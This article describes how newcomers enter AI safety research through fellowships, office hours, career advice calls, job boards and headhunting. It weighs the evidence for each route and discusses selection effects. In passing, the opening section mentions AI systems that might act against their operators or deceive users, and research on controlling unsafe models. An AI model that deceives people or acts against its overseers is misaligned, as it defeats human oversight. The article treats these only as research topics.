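# Mentorship pipelines in AI safety: how advice, internships and recommendations supply the field with researchers

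## How people become AI safety researchers

AI safety research is technical or policy research meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The harms range from criminals using a model to build a weapon to a future system acting against the people who run it. The field is young, with few professors and almost no degree programmes of its own, and many of its researchers came from machine learning, software engineering, mathematics or physics, often with help. A researcher answered their questions, an adviser introduced them to a colleague, or a mentor (an experienced researcher who guides a newcomer's project over weeks or months) took them on for a summer and later recommended them to an employer. These routes make up the field's mentorship pipelines.

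### What the work is and where people do it

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, places technical work on a spectrum from empirical to theoretical in its guide *AI safety technical research*. Empirical researchers run experiments on existing models, which takes a great deal of programming. They might test whether a model will deceive its users, or look inside its network for the computations behind an answer, which is called interpretability. Theoretical researchers reason about systems that do not exist yet, prove theorems and look for properties that a safe system ought to have. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a 2026 guide for newcomers, puts the empirical share at more than 80% of full-time researchers. That is one writer's estimate, though 80,000 Hours also describes theoretical jobs as scarcer. Research leads choose the questions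 and manage a team, while contributors carry out the work, often as engineers. Policy researchers study which rules and institutions would keep the technology in check.

Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, employ safety teams; Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are the best known. Universities such as Berkeley, Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon and MIT have research groups. Among the non-profits, METR tests models for dangerous abilities and Redwood Research studies how to keep control of a model that may be unsafe. Governments joined later. The UK's AI Security Institute lists more than 100 technical staff, and according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), they have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested. They report the gaps to the company, which tries to fix them. The field is small (80,000 Hours counted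 around 300 technical researchers in 2022, and the number has grown since), and most of it is based in the San Francisco Bay Area and London.

### Why newcomers depend on personal contact

AI safety has only parts of the route into the profession that chemistry offers, where students take a degree and then a doctorate in a supervisor's laboratory. 80,000 Hours told its readers that university courses on AI safety probably did not exist yet and that they would have to teach themselves. They could also take a doctorate in machine learning, as the vast majority of research leads have done. But a doctorate lasts four to six years, and getting into a top-20 programme requires something like a first-author workshop paper, co-authorship of a conference paper and references from academics. Newcomers therefore need research experience before they can get doctoral training, so someone has to take them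 on without it first.

Reading fills part of the gap, but it helps less with choosing a problem. Researchers disagree sharply about which approaches to safety will work, and a beginner cannot learn from a reading list which question is worth the next six months. MATS is a mentored fellowship, a programme outside the degree system that selects newcomers, pairs them with mentors and usually pays them for some months. Its organisers argued in *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022) that one-to-one work with a mentor was the best and quickest way to learn research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, and that reading alone served many people worse. They presented this as a belief, without data, and people who run a mentoring programme would be expected to believe it. Still, it fits what 80,000 Hours hears from the people it advises,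 many of whom try to learn alone and struggle without structure and guidance.

Mentors have been scarce from the start. When volunteers set up the first AI Safety Camp in 2018, many senior researchers were slow to answer emails asking them to advise the teams, according to what Linsefors, one of the founders, and a co-author wrote a month after the camp. Four years later, the MATS organisers said that mentors' time was their limiting constraint, so they would rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one. 80,000 Hours says jobs are hard to get because there are too few managers, which looks like the same problem at a later career stage.

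AI safety has no standard degree, so employers and programme staff rely on candidates' finished work and on recommendations from people who have seen them work. The fellowship that OpenAI opened in 2026 requires letters of reference but no particular academic credentials, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026). This policy lets people without a degree apply, but it puts those who don't know anyone who could recommend them at a disadvantage.

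### From first interest to a job

Nobody designed the sequence of steps by which people become AI safety researchers. When the *Roadmap* set one out, a former MATS employee commented that even insiders lacked such a clear view of the programmes and their order. The steps below follow the common order, which has many exceptions.

Most people start by reading or taking a short course. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, offers five- and six-day introductory courses that are fairly easy to get into. People who cannot yet program with language models may go on to ARENA, a month-long bootcamp that they can attend in person or work through online.

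Around this time, many of them ask for advice. They may book a call with a career adviser, a person or organisation that helps people choose and enter a career but does not supervise their research. They may also use a researcher's office hours, which are set aside for short conversations with people the researcher does not supervise. In its advice to applicants, MATS lists six organisations that offer free one-to-one calls.

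The next step is a first project. It might be an attempt to reproduce a published paper, a three-day hackathon, or a part-time online fellowship such as SPAR, which is unpaid but can be done alongside a job. The aim is to produce work that strangers can read and judge. A preprint or a post on a research forum has some value, but the *Roadmap* ranks a paper at a leading machine learning conference well above either.

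People then apply for a research internship (a temporary place under a mentor in a university lab or other research group) or a full-time fellowship of about three months. The *Roadmap* puts the chance of entering SPAR in autumn 2025 at about 20% for someone who applied to several projects, and the acceptance rate for MATS in summer 2026 at about 5%. From anecdotal evidence, its writer thinks the median entrant to a full-time fellowship already has a first-author paper at a leading conference or a comparable achievement. Afterwards, the newcomer applies for jobs, and the mentor, having worked with them, can provide a reference. The whole process takes several months in a good case, and the writer guesses that it takes a year or more in the median case.

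Many people skip steps. A machine learning researcher with several publications can go straight to the most selective fellowships or to a job, and 80,000 Hours tells strong software engineers to apply for contributor roles immediately, even if they have never worked in machine learning. As a rough test for research engineers, Google DeepMind's safety team once said that anyone who could reproduce a typical paper in a few hundred hours and shared the team's interests was probably worth interviewing. Other people repeat steps. The *Roadmap* warns that a first strong result will probably take several part-time fellowships in a row. Rejection is common and often temporary. In *how to be an ai safety research engineer*, the writer describes being rejected by BlueDot, whose courses they now help to teach.

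That writer also calls a degree second-class compared with a fellowship, which is hard to reconcile with the number of research leads who hold doctorates. Part of the disagreement is about which job the reader wants, since contributors need a doctorate far less than leads do. Timing may also explain part of it, because many of today's leads probably trained before the fellowships existed, so their doctorates are weak evidence of what a beginner needs now.

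One example is Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's team for mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour). Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, describes Nanda's path in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*. Nanda was a mathematics undergraduate who expected to go into finance or take a master's degree. He had heard of AI safety but did not necessarily see it as something he could work on. 80,000 Hours introduced him to several researchers, which helped him find internships. By Todd's account, he joined Google DeepMind in 2023 and has since mentored many newcomers.

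### How the routes grew

In the early 2010s the field had a few institutes and almost no organised way to enter it. Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety* dates the launch of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk to 2013. That year the field also drew closer to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and labour do the most good. 80,000 Hours, which is part of that movement, was early to recommend work on AI risk as a career. In April 2016 it announced a full profile of the problem in *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* and estimated total funding for the research at well under $10 million a year.

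In August 2016 the University of California, Berkeley, opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The centre announced a grant of $5,555,550 over five years from the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder with ties to effective altruism (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016). At $1.1 million a year, the grant was more than a tenth of what 80,000 Hours believed the whole field received. The funder argued in *UC Berkeley — Center for human-compatible AI* (2016) that an academic centre would help establish the field and make it easier for researchers to learn about the subject and work on it. A professor can also take on doctoral students and interns. But the centre grew slowly. It held its first annual workshop in May 2017 and appointed its first research scientist, Andrew Critch, in March 2018, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for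 Human-Compatible AI*.

People who had no such centre nearby began to improvise. Linda Linsefors went to a conference in London in November 2017 looking for research collaborators, and left with a vague plan to rent a venue and invite them. Tom McGrath overheard Linsefors describing the idea at an Open Philanthropy office hour and joined in. Thirty-two people applied to the resulting AI Safety Camp, the organisers accepted 25, and in April 2018 five teams spent ten days on research in a hostel on Gran Canaria. Linsefors and a co-author put the cost at €11,572, about €550 for each of the 21 who could come, excluding what the organisers paid themselves.

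The camp had no teachers, though teams could write to outside researchers. MATS, which began at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, was instead built around mentors. The organisers named six mentors for its second round, in summer 2022, and each mentor set the questions used to choose applicants. By 2026 a cohort had about 120 fellows and about 100 mentors, according to the alumni analysis *Where do MATS alumni go?*

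The field also gained new employers in 2023, when the British and American governments launched AI safety institutes. The first international summit on AI safety took place the same year. In 2025, 80,000 Hours narrowed its strategy to focus on the arrival of highly capable general AI, as it explained in *80 000 hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus*. That June it published *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?* (2025), a list of 67 resources for people learning technical safety, which included a section on fellowships.

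OpenAI's first safety fellowship runs from September 2026 to February 2027, and Anthropic expanded its fellows programme in May 2026. But Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* (2026) lists tracks in reinforcement learning and the performance of machine learning systems as well as safety, so a count of company fellows will overstate the number of new safety researchers.

### Selection effects, counterfactuals and comparison groups

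It is hard to tell whether a fellowship's alumni work in AI safety because of the fellowship. Like a selective school, a fellowship may choose people who would have succeeded without it.

Suppose that 1,000 children sit the entrance exam for a school with 100 places. Years later, 90% of the 100 children admitted have gone to university, compared with 40% of the 900 turned away. The school did not cause all of this difference of 50 percentage points, because the exam picked out children who were likely to reach university from any school. Part of the difference is therefore a selection effect, meaning one that arises because a programme chose promising people, not because it helped them.

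Measuring the school's own contribution requires knowing how the same 100 children would have done without it. This is called the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same person without the programme or the advice. Nobody can observe it, so researchers look for a comparison group of similar people who did not get the programme. The children who ranked 101st to 200th in the exam would serve fairly well. If 80 of them went to university, the school's apparent contribution falls from 50 percentage points to 10. Even 10 may be too high, because the pupils who got in had higher marks. The near-misses also went to school somewhere, perhaps somewhere good, so the 10 points measure the gain over the next-best school rather than over no school.

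The same problem is more serious for fellowships. If one applicant in twenty gets in, and the typical entrant has already published as a first author, many alumni would find research jobs even if the fellowship taught them nothing. MATS received 123 replies to a 2025 survey of its alumni, but *Where do MATS alumni go?* cautions that engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to answer, and that their views of how the programme affected them are subjective. Comparing alumni with rejected applicants is better, but imperfect, because rejected applicants try elsewhere. The writer whom BlueDot rejected, for example, would count as a success in a comparison group of people who didn't take its course.

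It is also hard to tell how much the introductions influenced Nanda's career. His earlier plans suggest that they changed its direction, but he had already heard of the field and was looking for advice, and the account comes from the organisation that made the introductions.

*SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, written by the founders of MATS, argued that many potential researchers had enough talent but were held back because they lacked contacts who could help them find a mentor, peers to discuss research with, money, or tolerance for risk. That would suggest mentorship programmes have a large effect on who enters the field. If so, most applicants who narrowly miss a place should end up in other work. If the programmes mainly pick people who would have entered the field anyway, these applicants should get AI safety jobs almost as often as the fellows do.

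## Office hours and advice calls with researchers

For many newcomers, mentorship starts with one conversation. It lasts between 15 minutes and an hour, is free, and commits neither side to a second. Some hosts are researchers who open a few slots a month in their calendars. Others are volunteers or staff of small non-profits, who know the field well but do no research in it.

### What a conversation adds to reading

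The host of office hours can help a newcomer choose a research question. In *Free Office Hours for Non-Traditional ML Researchers* (2020), Eric Jang offered free mentoring to people who wanted to do machine learning research without a doctorate. He had taken that route himself, joining Google as a software engineer in 2016 and gradually winning his colleagues' trust as a researcher. He thought such people lacked someone to teach them how to ask good questions and design experiments to answer them. A beginner can find plenty of open problems by reading, but may not know that their version of a problem is too big for a summer, or that someone tried it two years ago and gave up without publishing.

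A host can also say whether a plan is realistic. In *things that make me enjoy giving career advice*, a mentor who often talks to people hoping to work on AI safety calls this an important part of the job because the careers are competitive. The mentor finds it hard, since blunt feedback can hurt, and asks callers to say beforehand how much they want. Half an hour is probably enough to find a flaw in a plan, but it is a poor basis for judging someone's research ability.

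Criticism of work in progress can be very practical. Logan Riggs, an interpretability researcher, offered in *In the spirit of the season, you can book a call* to review papers and code, talk through conceptual problems and suggest next steps. Gurkenglas, in *get your math consultations here*, describes watching people write code. Most of them were helped by the advice to use a graphical debugger, which steps through a program and shows the value of each variable. Someone who misunderstands what their program does without realizing it has no reason to look for that advice.

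Calls also pass on what insiders know but rarely write down. 80,000 Hours' *How to have high impact conversations* advises experts to describe their working day and how they got their job, so that callers can judge whether the work would suit them. An expert may also introduce the caller to a colleague, but this is worth less than a mentor's reference because the expert has seen none of the caller's work.

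### From sign-up to follow-up

Jang asked applicants to email a CV, a statement of what they wanted from the advice and a couple of sentences on a research idea. Other hosts take bookings on a first-come, first-served basis. *AI Office Hours* (2025), which also covers machine learning in general, opens its slots a month ahead and takes bookings through a short form.

Before the call, the newcomer ideally writes a page of background and questions. The mentor in *things that make me enjoy giving career advice* prefers to read this during the call, and finds two hours on calls without preparation less tiring than a one-hour call plus an hour of preparation. The newcomer starts with their goals, their situation and what they have already tried, then describes their current plan, however rough, so the mentor can react to it. The mentor also likes newcomers to repeat advice back in their own words,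 which exposes misunderstandings. The mentor still expects about 90% of a typical conversation to be of little use and the other 10% to be very valuable, so it helps if newcomers interrupt when the conversation drifts.

The host of *AI Office Hours* wants everyone to leave with a clear next step. Some hosts also send next steps in writing. In *Learnings from a 'viral' Linkedin post*, a former Google employee describes advising people who had lost their jobs in 2026. One caller in London had already applied for AI safety jobs, and the follow-up email told them to sign up for local coaching, ask there about a career transition grant and meet other people in the field. The adviser also offered to read the caller's application to BlueDot and look for what had gone wrong.

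Most of these calls are one-offs. Arkose, a non-profit that advised machine learning professionals, spoke only once with 96% of them. The former Google employee held about 11 calls and took on two people for monthly coaching. *AI Office Hours* does not cover ongoing supervision, on the grounds that it needs a more structured arrangement, but its host is willing to discuss one separately.

People could book Jang's office hours every week or two and use him in place of a doctoral supervisor. He would not write their code or run their experiments, but he might ask to be a co-author if he spent more than roughly ten hours on work that looked publishable. He was open about the benefits to him, including getting more research done than he could alone. Riggs similarly reports that a colleague found their conversations about a project so useful that he invited Riggs to join it, and they wrote the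 paper together. Such conversations seem most likely to become collaborations when the person giving advice also wants to know the answer to the research question.

### Who offers calls

Jang has since left Google and broadened the service. In *ML Office Hours, v.2.0* he says he has mentored about 100 people and helped some of them get their first job offers in machine learning. He doesn't say how many got offers, and it is possible that few of the 100 went into AI safety.

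AI Safety Quest's volunteer peer advisers typically hold one to four 30-minute "navigation calls" a week to help newcomers find suitable courses, groups and next steps. The organisation trains the advisers but says they are typically not experts in AI safety. They can therefore explain which programmes exist, but a caller who wants to know whether an experiment makes sense needs to ask someone else. The group also runs drop-in virtual office hours and sessions for forming teams. It was active in March 2026 but appears to be small, as it was aiming to recruit two more advisers in autumn 2025.

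Newcomers can find these people through the public list on AISafety.com, a directory of resources for the field. Robertson (2025) announced the list in *14+ AI Safety Advisors You Can Speak to* because many people who want to work on AI safety do not know that such calls exist. Anyone in the field who wants to offer calls can register with a booking link. In March 2026 the list, titled *Advisors*, had 19 active entries. Most were organisations giving career advice, including 80,000 Hours. Only four were individuals listed under their own name or a pseudonym, and only one of them, Gurkenglas, offered advice on alignment research.

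AI safety researchers with regular, public office hours are hard to find. Riggs's offer was for one month in winter 2024, when he was tired of coding but still happy to talk about research all day. David Quarel takes bookings for video calls or meetings at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office. Karolina Korgul, a doctoral student in AI safety at Oxford, invites people to get in touch for a coffee chat or mentoring. Softmax instead holds *Alignment Hours*, monthly group gatherings in San Francisco for researchers and engineers.

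Mox, a coworking space in the same city, held an AI safety day in 2026 with three sets of office hours. The hosts came from Manifund (a funding platform), an initiative for AI whistleblowers, and 80,000 Hours. They could tell visitors a good deal about funding and jobs, but none came from a research group. None of these hosts reports how many conversations they had or what visitors went on to do.

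### Arkose's results

Arkose kept much better records than the others. It offered calls to professors, doctoral students, and industry researchers and engineers who had experience in machine learning but were new to AI safety. It closed in 2025 after applying to all the major funders of this kind of work and several minor ones. Between December 2023 and its closure, it called 311 people, for an average of 37 minutes each.

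Staff found most callers through cold emails, which they sent to between 200 and 500 machine learning professionals a week. Of these, 2.3% responded. On the call, staff explained the catastrophic risks, related safety research to the caller's expertise and discussed specific jobs, grants and courses. Afterwards they could introduce the caller to one of 41 experts. They also offered to follow up on callers' progress, and 114 people set goals for this.

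Of the 52% of callers who gave feedback, 78% said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. If the call did nothing for the rest, the share of all callers falls to about 41%. A more serious problem is that people answered immediately after the call, before they had done anything, so "accelerated" was a prediction. The mentor in *things that make me enjoy giving career advice* considers news from a few months later a much better guide than how someone feels when the call ends. Another reason for caution is that, according to *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, most academics will agree that the problem matters if someone explains it reasonably well, which is a much smaller step than changing career.

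Arkose asked again after six months. When it applied for funding after 223 calls, it had 12 replies. Five of those people had applied for jobs because of the call, and three had done research that they said they would not otherwise have done. These are the kinds of outcome that matter, but the 12 people who replied can't be treated as representative of everyone who had a call. The evidence for Arkose's introductions to experts looks stronger. Six weeks after the introductions, 9 of the 14 people who gave feedback had spoken to the expert, and all 9 rated the contact valuable or extremely valuable.

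The same application compares two advisers. Vael Gates, who founded Arkose, had been a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, while Victoria Brook, who took over the calls, had a background in medicine and neuroscience. Among those who gave feedback, 79% of Gates's callers and 76% of Brook's reported acceleration. The similar figures may mean that an adviser doesn't need to be a machine learning researcher to be useful at this stage, or that people asked straight after a friendly call give similar answers whether the adviser was good or average.

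Arkose's results are easier to believe because it sought out people who knew little about AI safety. Such people were less likely to enter the field unaided, and without Arkose most of them would probably have continued their existing research.

For most other hosts, only testimonials exist. Gurkenglas says that almost every user, meaning four people, wrote in praise of the consultations. AI Safety Quest's fundraising page includes one supporter's comment that the work is neglected. Jang's results come from his own summary. The former Google employee did list outcomes in July 2026, about two months after the post that attracted the callers. They included at least five applications to BlueDot, one acceptance to a security residency and a candidate in late interviews. BlueDot separately reported five applications from people who credited the post. It had also paid to advertise the post, so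 some of the applicants may never have spoken to the adviser.

### The cost in researchers' time

*AI Office Hours* now has six 15-minute slots a month, which comes to 18 hours and 72 conversations a year. Supervision takes much more time. A mentor who met a newcomer for an hour a week over a 12-week project, and spent another hour a week reading results and drafts, would spend 24 hours on the project. That is equal to 96 slots, or 16 months of *AI Office Hours*. Even Jang's ten-hour threshold for asking about co-authorship equals 40 slots.

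A researcher with 24 hours to give could hold 96 fifteen-minute calls or mentor a newcomer through one project at two hours a week for three months. The calls are the better choice only if together they do more good than the finished project, and most of them will change little. None of these hosts has published figures that would settle the comparison. Preparation, missed appointments and follow-up emails also add to the time each call takes. The project leaves the newcomer with work to show and a mentor who can write a reference, which short calls do not. But few researchers can commit to a three-month project, and many could spare fifteen minutes for a call.

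Arkose and AI Safety Quest spare researchers most of this by having someone else take the first call, so that experts speak only to people whose interests match theirs. This requires funding. Arkose put its cost at around $1,000 a call, assuming $25,000 a month and about 300 calls a year. It actually held 311 calls in about 18 months, which at the same monthly cost works out at nearly $1,450 each, or roughly $3,600 for every person who reported acceleration, most commonly of one to three months. Arkose considered that a great outcome for someone as senior as a professor, and the price is low if the professor really does move into safety research sooner. Its funders either doubted this or had better uses for the money, and they gave Arkose little explanation.

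### One person's opinion, and who gets to hear it

A newcomer who makes just one call may hear only one faction's view of the field. The mentor in *things that make me enjoy giving career advice* asks callers not to take the advice too seriously, and warns that another adviser would probably disagree on several points. 80,000 Hours suggests that experts state the limits of their knowledge at the start, mention when others disagree, and write down answers they often repeat. At *Mentorship Hour*, held at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, participants sat at round tables with mentors for 45 minutes. A bell halfway through prompted them to change tables or topics, which gave them a chance to get a second opinion.

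Unequal access is harder to fix. Some people never think of writing to a stranger for advice, and a host who announces free slots on a personal blog mostly reaches its existing readers. Some events limit attendance on purpose. *Alignment Researcher Coffee Time*, a weekly online discussion, admitted only members of a specialist forum and people they invited, mainly so that nobody had to explain the basics each time. Arkose's emails reached people with no contacts in AI safety, but it chose many of them for their papers at top conferences, so they already had research experience.

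The LinkedIn post brought in a wider public. The adviser had expected people who had read about AI safety and wanted help with their next move, but many needed an introduction to the subject. Within a day, 27 people had booked. By the time the account appeared, about 11 of them had spoken to the adviser, several had cancelled or not turned up, and some still had calls to come. After the first day the adviser replaced the open calendar with an intake form, and 12 people who had filled it in were soon waiting for an answer.

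## Career advisers: calls, introductions, job listings and headhunting

80,000 Hours received 9,444 applications for career advice in 2024 and held 1,317 calls, according to its own review of its recent work (80,000 Hours, 2025). The calls are free because donors fund them. Its advisers also introduce callers to people in the field, its job board lists openings, and its headhunters send employers lists of candidates.

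Almost all the published figures on these services come from the organisation itself. It warned that its review was more positive than a longer one would have been, because problems are harder to write about clearly. The services also cover other causes, such as biosecurity and animal welfare, so none of the totals is a count of AI safety researchers.

### Who gets a call

Applications grew tenfold in four years, while the number of calls levelled off after 2022.

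| Year | Applications | Calls | Calls per 100 applications | Average usefulness rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 909 | 284 | 31 | 5.91 |
| 2021 | 2,193 | 831 | 38 | 5.98 |
| 2022 | 5,663 | 1,423 | 25 | 5.88 |
| 2023 | 7,949 | 1,507 | 19 | 5.91 |
| 2024 | 9,444 | 1,317 | 14 | 6.03 |

Some people have more than one call, so a new applicant's chance of getting one in 2024 was probably a little below 14%. 80,000 Hours has raised its bar for accepting applicants, which cut the number of calls by about a fifth. It is also short of advisers. In May 2026 it posted a recruitment notice for new ones to hold 10 to 12 calls a week. When a reader asked why it had not expanded sooner, the reply was that the delay had probably been a mistake.

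The post allows a rough estimate of the salary cost per call. An adviser who held 11 calls a week for 46 weeks would hold about 500 a year, which at the advertised salary of $121,000 to $205,000 comes to between $240 and $410 each. The actual pace seems to be slower. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*, which covers the second half of 2025, gives a target of roughly 300 calls for four advisers in the following quarter, or $400 to $680 a call. Arkose's figure of nearly $1,450 isn't comparable because it covered everything Arkose spent.

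According to 80,000 Hours' *Free, personalised, and impact-focused career advising*, applicants should make social impact one of their main career goals, approach it analytically and be able to excel in a challenging career. They should also be open to the possibility of rapid AI progress, interested in the problems the organisation considers most pressing, and somewhat familiar with its ideas. They do not need a worked-out plan. The application form takes about ten minutes and has two substantive questions, about which problems the applicant finds most pressing and which careers they are considering.

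These criteria are sensible for a service with few advisers, but they favour people who might have changed career without a call, such as those who have read the career guide, worry about AI and do well at difficult jobs. Arkose instead wrote to people who knew little about AI safety.

An AI system now does part of the screening. Staff developed its criteria from more than 20,000 hand-reviewed applications and more than 6,000 calls. When they are highly confident that the system's decision matches what a staff member would decide, the decision may take effect without anyone checking it. This appears to conflict with a promise elsewhere on the same page that staff read every application individually. Applicants can ask for a second review or reapply. The method's weakness is that it relies on past decisions that may have been wrong, since an adviser who turns someone down rarely learns what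 the call would have achieved.

Most of the advisers are not AI safety researchers. Daniel Dewey is an exception. He has worked on reducing existential risk from AI since 2011, including as an independent alignment researcher. The others include a former equity analyst, a former management consultant and a former legislative staffer from Canada. Like AI Safety Quest's volunteers, these advisers are better able to compare careers than to judge a research idea.

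### What happens in the call

Successful applicants receive a booking link, choose an adviser and answer more questions. The preparation form has asked which options they are considering and why, what kinds of role would suit them, and what they are most unsure about. Callers fairly often say that filling it in was useful in itself, so some of the benefit probably comes from setting aside time to think, which people could also do with a friend. Since late 2025, callers have also been able to prepare with a chatbot.

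On the video call, the adviser goes through the options and suggests next steps. In the advisers' experience, calls have helped most when the adviser knew of a particular job, internship or project that suited the caller and was new to them. Encouragement has also mattered more than one might expect, because job hunting is unpleasant enough that people apply for too little, and because families and classmates may find an unusual career plan strange. Discussing which of the world's problems matters most has been less useful than it sounds, perhaps because the question needs much more thought than a call allows.

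Much of the advice given to people who want to work on AI safety is the same each time, and a former adviser wrote it down in *How to get into AI safety in three months*. It recommends a couple of dozen hours of basic reading, side projects to test fit, quick feedback, meeting people and starting to apply. The adviser thinks many driven people can make the move in three months, while the *Roadmap* offers a guess of a year or more for the median newcomer. Both could be right for the people they describe, because the adviser's callers had passed a selective screening, and AI safety jobs in policy or operations may not require the papers that research fellowships look for.

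Many people have only one call, though some advisers stay in touch. 80,000 Hours is most willing to arrange a second call when something has changed, for example when a caller has explored several options and cannot decide between the last two.

### Introductions and the case of Zac Kenton

An adviser may also introduce the caller to an expert, a hiring manager or a possible mentor. This is less dependable than recommending something to read, because the adviser must know the right person at the right time. 80,000 Hours tells people it turns down that the decision can depend on this kind of luck.

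The advising page includes the story of Zac Kenton, a research scientist at Google DeepMind. 80,000 Hours introduced him to experts and to others interested in following a similar path. Kenton says these introductions played a big part in his getting an internship at Mila, the Montreal machine learning institute founded by Yoshua Bengio, and that 80,000 Hours also helped him win an effective altruism grant for research related to AI safety. 80,000 Hours gives a similar account of Neel Nanda's start in the field.

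Such accounts are good evidence of how an introduction can work, but poor evidence of how often it does. 80,000 Hours has advised more than 6,000 people one-on-one, according to its *80 000 hours is hiring for several operations roles*, and it chose a handful to quote. If only one in a hundred of those 6,000 would have found an excellent job without any help, it would still have 60 successful people to choose from, many of them grateful for a friendly conversation. People who were introduced to an expert and never heard back are unlikely to be quoted.

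Kenton is also careful to say "a big part", which allows that his own ability and other factors helped him get the place. He does not say what he would have done without the introductions, and he may not know.

### Measuring plan changes

80,000 Hours has tried to improve on testimonials by recording plan changes, which are changes in people's career plans that an advice organisation attributes partly to its own work. In the late 2010s, its annual impact survey drew more than 1,000 responses, too many to investigate in full, so staff contacted people who seemed to have made a significant change and rated cases by size. They also checked on people who had reported large changes in earlier years, and followed the most important cases for several years. They did not follow up with people who said only that an article had made another path slightly more likely.

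Staff lowered some of the ratings when they learned more. This willingness to reduce their own score makes the method more credible than a one-off survey. But they still had to judge how much good a new career would do and how much of it to credit to 80,000 Hours. An organisation with different views about which careers matter could have reached quite different totals from the same interviews.

The organisation now shows applicants simpler figures. Of the people it has advised, 76% said they had changed their plans to something with a higher impact, and 95% would recommend the service to a friend. The page does not give the number of respondents or how long after the call they answered. People who read the career guide before applying may have learned from 80,000 Hours what counts as high impact, so their answers may partly reflect whether they agree with it.

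The usefulness ratings don't help much either. They stayed between 5.88 and 6.03 out of 7 from 2020 to 2024, while calls per 100 applications fell by more than half. If choosing callers more strictly had made the calls much more useful, the ratings would probably have risen more. The stricter selection may have achieved little, but callers may also give about a six to any call they enjoy, regardless of how useful it was.

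It is easier to work out what would have happened without an adviser for some kinds of help than for others. Callers can say whether they had already heard of an internship the adviser mentioned, but if the adviser helped them make a plan, neither person can really tell whether the caller would have made the same plan alone a month later. Several organisations may also have influenced the same person. In the 2024 survey of the effective altruism community, 34% of respondents listed 80,000 Hours among the biggest influences on their ability to do good, and only personal connections ranked higher. Respondents could name several influences, and people who had drifted away from the community were unlikely to answer.

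80,000 Hours should be able to find a comparison group, because more than 8,000 applications in 2024 did not lead to a call. It could follow up both the applicants it narrowly rejected and those it narrowly accepted. Choosing at random among borderline applicants would be better still, and at least one randomised trial of career advice calls has been run. 80,000 Hours has since hired Victoria Brook, who made many of Arkose's calls, to study the effects of its programmes full time.

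### The job board

The job board reaches far more people than the advisers can. It listed 5,498 vacancies in 2024, and users clicked through to them 961,519 times. 80,000 Hours knows of 142 people who got an opportunity that year after finding it on the board, or about one for every 6,800 clicks. The count includes volunteer projects and grants as well as jobs. 80,000 Hours believes the true number could be up to three times as high, because people report late or not at all.

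80,000 Hours later surveyed employers instead, contacting 91 organisations and learning of around 181 placements it had not known about. The survey fed into a total that goes back to 2018, so these placements should not be read as one year's results. At the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, applicants from the job board made up about 20.8% of the top candidates. The median organisation rated the board 8 out of 10 as a source of applicants, the same as in 2024, although the number of weaker applicants had grown.

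The 20.8% is one of the more informative figures because it comes from the people hiring and concerns the quality of applicants. But about half the organisations gave no usable answer, and those that had hired well from the board probably had more reason to look up the details.

It is also unclear how many of these candidates would have applied anyway. Someone who saw a job at the UK's AI Security Institute on the board might have found it on the institute's own site a week later. If they had missed it, the institute would probably have hired someone else. The board's contribution is then the difference between the person hired and the runner-up, plus whatever the runner-up did instead. That difference may be small when a field has many more good applicants than jobs, but it is larger for senior or unusual roles that employers struggle to fill.

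The placements also include fellowships such as MATS. A newcomer who saw MATS on the job board, got in and was later hired by a research group could appear in both organisations' results, so adding their totals could count the same career twice.

### Headhunting

Headhunting starts when a hiring manager describes the person they need for a role. 80,000 Hours then searches its database and sends the manager a list of names. The manager decides whom to contact, and 80,000 Hours does not try to persuade the candidates or help to assess them.

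The organisation first ran this service from 2018 to January 2021, then paused it because early data suggested that advising did more good for the money. It restarted the service in 2023. By then it knew many more people, there were more jobs in AI safety, and it expected powerful AI sooner, which made a service with quick results more attractive. It carried out 98 searches in 2023 and 129 in 2024. In 2024 it sent employers 3,960 names, about 31 per search.

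A search used to take a staff member two to five hours. In April 2025 the team began having a language model draw up the list and a person check it, which takes as little as five minutes. The number of searches rose to 100 in the second quarter, from a previous record of 47. But by the end of the year the team had decided that a few excellent searches for the most important employers were worth more than many good ones, and it shifted back towards human searches with AI assistance.

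By September 2025 the team had run 491 searches since the restart and knew of 24 placements in which the search had made some difference, about one for every 20 searches. More than half the searches were in 2025, so some hiring was probably still under way. The half-year update also reports 647 "strong new leads", people whom a hiring manager contacted and had not known about before. A lead is much easier to produce than a hire, but the leads show that employers were learning of people they would otherwise have missed.

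80,000 Hours applied a fairly strict test to 15 placements from 2025. In each, the employer hired someone who had not applied by another route and whom it was not otherwise considering. An employer can check both points, so this is better evidence than a caller's memory of why they changed their plans. 80,000 Hours also says the roles would probably have stayed empty, but the test does not show that, since an employer might have hired its second choice or advertised again. Nor does the test show that the field gained a researcher, because a person hired from another AI safety group leaves a vacancy there.

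De Santis (2026) gave newer figures in an August recruitment post for 80,000 Hours. In the previous quarter, the team had run 187 searches for 79 organisations, using a database of more than 16,000 candidates. Hiring managers had contacted about three times as many of its candidates as in a typical quarter. Since 2025, the team had helped to place more than 40 people, though "helped to place" may be a looser standard than the one used for the earlier figure of 24.

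About half the people eventually hired for roles where the organisation had searched for candidates had never been in its database, so a better search could not have found them. According to the post, the range and quality of the data were the team's biggest constraint. For newcomers, a call or an application may therefore also be useful later, if it gets their name in front of employers. The organisation planned to recruit someone to collect more names, partly through partnerships with fellowships, though these would mostly add people who had already got through one selection process.

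### The decision to concentrate on AI

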